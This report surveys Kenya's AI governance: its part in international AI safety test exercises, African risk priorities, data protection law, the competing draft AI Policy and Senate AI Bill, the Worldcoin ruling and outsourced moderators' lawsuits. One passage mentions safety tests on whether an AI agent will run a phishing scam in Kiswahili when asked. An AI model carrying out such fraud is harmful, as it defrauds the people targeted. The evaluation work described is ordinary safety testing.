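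Adan and colleagues make the best case that Kenya's role remains limited. They recorded what each member did in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading the tests also ran the models. Only Kenya and Canada had no record of running any. In the agent exercise, four non-leading members contributed substantially to the design, and all of them except Kenya also ran tests. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the marking guides. Adan and colleagues call this "extractive collaboration", their term for projects in which African participants contribute labour, data or limited design work while others control the infrastructure.

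That label seems too harsh. The Kenyan team chose what its ten tasks would test and received credit as co-authors. Canada's similar position suggests that national income does not fully explain the division of labour. Kenya may have agreed to specialise, a possibility acknowledged in the study. Reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

The study is right, however, that taking part in a test does not give a country the means to repeat it. Singapore put the prompts and scoring measures from the February exercise on an open-source platform, and both models were free to download. Kenya could therefore rerun the Kiswahili tests on newer models if it had staff and some rented computing power. This would be a cheap first project for a national institute and a better sign of progress than attending another meeting.

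Kenya has been less visible in the Network's recent technical writing. Around the 2026 Seoul meeting, members completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, covering how to choose tests, compare results, bring out a model's full abilities and keep records. Singapore, Canada and France each published another paper, according to UK AISI. France's covered what evaluators should prioritize when time, computing power and expertise are limited, a subject to which Kenya would have had much to contribute.

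One alternative to a Kenyan institute is a shared African one. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* calls Kenya's membership an encouraging first step but argues that regional cooperation may be more realistic than building a sophisticated testing body in every country. Segun and colleagues also propose an African institute, and safety tests in at least 25 African languages. Kenya would have less control over a shared institute, but its own has no budget or opening date, so a working shared one would probably be more useful to it.

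### What "safety" means in Kenyan policy

Kenya's fraud tasks reflect a wider African emphasis on harms that people already face. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. It distinguishes "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or advanced AI pursuing goals that harm people.

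Every government in the study presented AI mainly as a route to development. Kenya paid more attention to safety than most, and the study rated both its strategy and its public statements medium-high on that measure. But the study found that African governments focused overwhelmingly on proximate risks and said little about structural ones.

The division is less clear in Kenya's case than this suggests. The paper notes that the Strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms, and both are forms of the dependence and concentrated power that the paper calls structural. The Strategy says little about losing control of very capable AI. The paper's rating of the Strategy's institutional detail as "substantive" also looks generous, given the gaps in the Strategy's project tables.

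Kenya has good reasons for its emphasis. Iluobe and Selvan point out that near-term harms have identifiable victims, create political pressure and fall under laws that governments already know how to use. A government short of money for health and schools may reasonably deal with these harms first. Segun and colleagues add that powerful countries increasingly treat safety as a technical matter, which could leave out the social and economic damage that African countries are more exposed to. Both papers cite Kenya's 2022 election, when altered audio and social media bots inflamed ethnic tensions.

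Iluobe and Selvan nevertheless want governments to give structural risks more weight, because countries are choosing infrastructure and standards now and those choices will be hard to reverse. No African parliament alone can control the development of frontier models, so governments that stay out of international talks may have to follow rules that others wrote. Iluobe and Selvan also suspect that large technology companies influence which risks governments take seriously.

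This is a persuasive argument for Kenya to stay in the Network, but Kenya would not have to give up its present priorities to do so. An agent that will run a phishing scam in Kiswahili when asked is an immediate danger to Kenyans, and it also shows that a capable model's safeguards have failed. There is also some Kenyan interest in the wider risks. Kimaiyo reported that officials and researchers met at Daystar University in September 2026 to discuss the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI.

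## How is AI regulated in Kenya while there is no AI law?

Kenya regulates AI through its data protection law, the rules for individual sectors such as banking, and the courts. The courts have ordered the deletion of Kenyans' iris scans and allowed content moderators to sue Meta in Nairobi, but in both cases they acted long after the alleged harm. The ministry and a senator have proposed different ways to fill the gaps in regulation.

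### What already binds AI companies

The Data Protection Act, 2019, applies whenever an AI system processes personal data. It covers organisations in Kenya and foreign ones that process the data of people located there. They need a lawful basis for using the data, such as consent, and must assess the risks before any processing likely to threaten people's rights.

The Act also has a rule on automated decisions, the nearest thing Kenya has to an AI law. People have a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal consequences for them or significantly affects them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, another law authorises or the person has consented to. Even then, the organisation must notify the person in writing, who can ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision with human involvement.

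This rule matters most for mobile loans. Latif (2026) points out in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* that lending apps already use people's transactions, social networks and phone data to decide in real time who gets credit and at what price. In its 2022 rules for digital lenders, the Central Bank acknowledges that algorithms make these decisions but does not regulate how they make them. A rejected borrower can ask for a human review under the Data Protection Act, but no financial regulator has set standards for the scoring itself.

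As critics say, the Act itself does not require companies to explain automated decisions, but regulations made under it in 2021 require them to give meaningful information about the logic involved and take steps to prevent bias. Enforcement is the bigger weakness, because the maximum fine is very small for a large foreign technology firm. The Data Protection Commissioner can fine a company at most Sh5 million (about $39,000) or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.

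Latif identifies two other gaps. The Act requires organisations to collect data for a specific purpose, but developers often train models on data that people gave for another purpose. The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, 2018, targets unauthorised access to computers, but an attacker can manipulate a chatbot through its prompts without gaining such access.

The constitution also limits what the government can do with automated systems. JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* describes a High Court decision to suspend automated traffic fines, which drivers had little chance to contest before the penalties took effect. In mid-2026 the court struck down a power that let a government cybercrime committee disable websites and apps suspected of hosting unlawful content. According to CADE's *Kenya High Court finds parts of Cybercrimes Amendment Act unconstitutional*, the court found the power lacked adequate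 safeguards and judicial oversight. The committee could have used it to shut down an AI app without going to a judge.

### The ministry's route: a policy before a law

The Strategy called for an AI policy and soft regulation first, with an act to follow as AI matured. But when Kabogo launched the Strategy in March 2025, he promised to send Parliament an AI bill within four months, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*. The ministry instead began work on the policy late that year.

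A technical committee of academics, officials, start-ups, civil society and international partners drafted the AI policy. The lead implementing partner was KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network, and the British High Commission paid for the process, iAfrica reports. The committee planned to have substantial drafts by March 2026 and a final policy by June. Mary Kerema, the ministry's secretary for ICT, said the policy would provide the overarching framework for developing strategies, although Kenya had already published its AI strategy.

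The committee missed its June target. The ministry took public comments on the draft Policy from 21 July to 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya*. Two weeks is a short time for comment on a policy that covers every sector of the economy. Kabogo said that the public's ideas would shape how Kenya governs AI, as quoted in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

According to Khusoko, the draft Policy covers blockchain, robotics, extended reality and quantum computing as well as AI, as long as a technology meets at least two of four tests. The tests include how quickly the technology is changing and whether existing law leaves gaps.

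The draft Policy spreads responsibility across several bodies. A national steering committee would provide direction, a council established by law would work alongside it, and a secretariat in the ministry would support the work. Technical groups, sector regulators and county governments would also take part. CIPIT calls this a hybrid model, with central oversight and distributed implementation. It makes sense to leave bank AI to the Central Bank and medical AI to health regulators because they know their industries. But Kenya would need a new law to create the council, and the ministry would have to find money for the secretariat.

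The proposed rules resemble those in the Senate's bill, despite the dispute between the two routes. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's draft AI policy is open for public feedback* describes risk tiers, audits, a public register and a Kenya AI Safety Institute. The main difference is how the rules would become binding. In *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*, Issaias and Khaoma explain that the law firm Bowmans expects the changes to come through amendments to existing laws. That could avoid duplicating regulators, but amending several laws may take Parliament longer than passing one.

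Civil society groups have asked for more protection of rights. *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy* (Kambua, 2026) describes a submission that CIPESA, an African digital rights organisation, sent to the drafting committee in August. The submission called for stronger safeguards and closer alignment with regional and international AI frameworks. In early December, a Senate committee was still advising colleagues to wait for the national policy.

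### The Senate's route: an AI commissioner

Senator Nyamu published her AI Bill on 19 February 2026, while the ministry's committee was still drafting. The bill had its first reading on 2 April. The official digest, Parliament of Kenya's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), describes a new Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner that would inspect premises and systems, investigate complaints, keep a public register of high-risk AI and run regulatory sandboxes.

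The Commissioner would sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Tier | Systems covered | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Those that pose severe threats | Use is a crime, apart from exceptions set in regulations |
| High risk | Those used in critical sectors such as health, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration | Risk and human rights assessments before use, record-keeping and human oversight |
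| Limited risk | Those with moderate risks | Lighter duties |
| Minimal risk | Those with negligible risks | Lighter duties |

The highest penalty is a fine of up to Sh5 million, two years in prison, or both. It applies to offences such as using a banned system, skipping a high-risk assessment and making harmful deepfakes of people without their consent. Failing to meet transparency duties or obstructing the Commissioner carries a fine of up to Sh1 million, six months in prison, or both. Directors who knew of a company's offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty. Some press accounts mention fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, but neither appears in the digest.

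The office would be only partly independent. Latif regards it as the Bill's most important contribution because an independent office is better protected from political interference than a ministry department. But the president could remove the Commissioner on a Cabinet Secretary's recommendation, after an investigation by the Public Service Commission. A Cabinet Secretary would also make the detailed regulations and present the office's budget to the National Assembly.

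Nyamu's main argument is that Parliament passed the existing laws before anyone foresaw what AI would do. She told Spice FM in March that Kenyans were taking false information as "gospel truth" and that unregulated AI could replace jobs, according to The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*. The interior ministry has also argued for urgency. In *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, Ngugi (2026) reported in July that the ministry's Principal Secretary, Raymond Omollo, had warned of AI being used to manipulate public opinion before the 2027 election.

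Latif also wants an AI law but finds serious gaps in the Bill. If an algorithm wrongly refused someone a loan, that person would have a right to an explanation but no new right to sue for damages. A Kenyan hospital could be liable for using a faulty diagnostic tool, but the foreign company that built the underlying model would have no duties under the Bill. Latif points to South Korea, where a law in force since January 2026 places duties on foreign operators whose services Koreans use. The Bill also gives finance regulators no seat on the Commissioner's advisory committee, although Kenya uses AI most in finance.

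Others oppose the Bill because they think it would regulate too much, too soon. *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* (Gichana, 2026) argues that complying with the Bill could stifle new companies and that existing regulators can already do many of the Commissioner's jobs. Risper Onyango, a data protection expert, told The Standard that one law could not deal properly with AI in every sector and that the Bill did nothing to encourage innovation.

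### The Senate committee's advice to wait

The Senate's ICT committee sided with the critics. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reported on 16 October that the committee considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, and feared the costs would drive local developers out of the market. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill.

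The complaint about heavy rules is stronger than the one about penalties. The high-risk tier covers all of agriculture, so a start-up offering farmers audio advice, one of the uses the Strategy is meant to encourage, might need a human rights assessment first. The proposed fines are no higher than the maximum administrative fine under the Data Protection Act. That act also has a general criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison, while the Bill's longest term is two years. The committee could have recommended a narrower high-risk tier and kept the rest of the Bill.

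Its advice closely matches the ministry's approach. CIPIT notes that the ministry's draft National Data Governance Policy of May 2026 cautions against laws that are not part of a coherent wider framework. There is a good case for agreeing on who does what before creating a new regulator, but the ministry has already missed its own deadlines for a bill and a policy.

The full Senate does not appear to have voted. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page by the parliamentary tracker Mzalendo, listed the Bill at second reading in August with no recorded vote. The committee's recommendation does not by itself defeat the Bill, but it makes passage before the 2027 election much less likely.

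### The High Court petition

Three activists, John Wangai, Peter Agoro and Antony Manyara, tried to force the ministry to move faster. They asked the High Court at Kerugoya to stop the government from deploying or authorising "high-risk" AI until the court had ruled on their petition. They also wanted the court to order the government to publish a draft AI policy, according to Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent*. Their concerns included election deepfakes, biased credit scoring and facial recognition.

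Justice Edward Muriithi agreed on 5 February 2026 that the case was urgent but refused to halt any AI systems, Nairobi Leo reports. He considered the request too far-reaching to grant before hearing from the government, and set a hearing for 19 February (Walter, 2026, *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya*). He did not rule on whether the lack of an AI law breaches the constitution. In July the ministry published the draft Policy, one of the things the petitioners had asked for, although it had begun the drafting before their case reached the judge.

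### Worldcoin: existing law put to the test

The best-known test of Kenya's data protection law was Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency and identity project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. The project scans people's irises with a metal sphere called an Orb to prove that each user is a unique human. Its founders expect such proof to become more important as AI improves. When Worldcoin launched worldwide in July 2023, crowds queued in Nairobi to exchange scans for tokens worth about Sh7,000. More than 350,000 Kenyans took part.

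The Data Protection Commissioner's office registered the company behind the project, Tools for Humanity, in spring 2023. In May it told the company to stop collecting biometric data, but the company continued. The interior ministry, then led by Kithure Kindiki, who is now deputy president, ordered the scans to stop on 2 August 2023. The ICT ministry was responsible for data protection policy but did not order the suspension. Its Cabinet Secretary at the time, Eliud Owalo, had to answer MPs' questions about the project alongside Kindiki.

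A special committee of the National Assembly investigated Worldcoin and recommended in September that the Communications Authority disable the company's online platforms and that police investigate it. The police closed their file in June 2024, with the agreement of the Director of Public Prosecutions, and took no further action.

In the civil case, however, the High Court ruled on 5 May 2025 for Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group that had challenged the data collection. The court found that the company had not carried out an adequate data protection impact assessment and that offering tokens had undermined people's consent. Justice Roselyne Aburili ordered the company to delete the biometric data within seven days under the Commissioner's supervision. Compliance with such an order is difficult to check because a regulator can inspect the systems a company shows it but cannot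 easily rule out other copies.

The Worldcoin judgment is good evidence that Kenya can deal with some harmful uses of technology without an AI law. The Data Protection Act already required risks to be assessed in advance, and the court enforced that requirement against a foreign company. But the judgment came 21 months after the suspension, and the company had ignored the regulator early on, when stopping would have protected the most people. An AI commissioner who could impose only the same small fines might have done no better.

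### The people who label data and moderate content

Kenyans also do much of the human work behind AI and social media. Data labellers tag text, images and video so that models can learn from them, and content moderators remove abusive posts. Foreign companies usually hire them through contractors such as Sama, an American outsourcing firm with a large operation in Nairobi.

In January 2023, Time magazine reported that Sama workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour labelling text for OpenAI, which used the labels to help make ChatGPT less toxic. Some of the text described child sexual abuse, murder and torture. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and had access to counselling. Workers told Time the counselling was inadequate. Sama ended the contract early and later left content moderation altogether.

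Most of the legal action has concerned Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, alleging exploitation and union suppression. More than 180 other moderators sued the following year over mass dismissals. They also alleged that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, had refused to hire them because they had worked for Sama.

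A psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators, according to medical reports filed in December 2024. They had volunteered to be assessed as part of the lawsuit, so the figure does not measure how common the disorder is among all moderators. It is still strong evidence that many of them needed more care than they received.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it did not operate in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024 and allowed both cases to continue. The ruling matters for other foreign technology firms that use Kenyan contractors, but the court did not decide whether Meta employed the moderators or owed them compensation.

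The government has treated outsourcing mainly as a source of jobs. In 2024 the Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, sponsored a bill that would make contractors, rather than their clients, liable for workers' claims. This might reassure foreign clients, but workers would be unable to bring claims against the companies with the most money and the most control over what workers see.

At its June 2026 meeting, the Cabinet adopted an outsourcing policy and formed a new AI committee, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*. Because it is a policy and not a law, the outsourcing policy cannot itself give workers an enforceable right to better pay or counselling. The ministry's draft National Data Governance Policy is more critical of the industry. It treats low-paid data annotation as exploitative, according to Gichana (2026) in *A Deep-Dive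 of the Draft Data Governance Policy, 2026*.

Nyamu's AI Bill would probably do little for these workers. It would require companies to assess which jobs AI might displace and to help with retraining, but the digest mentions no standards for data labelers' pay or mental health. Employment law and the Meta cases therefore matter more to them than the choice between the ministry's route and the Senate's.
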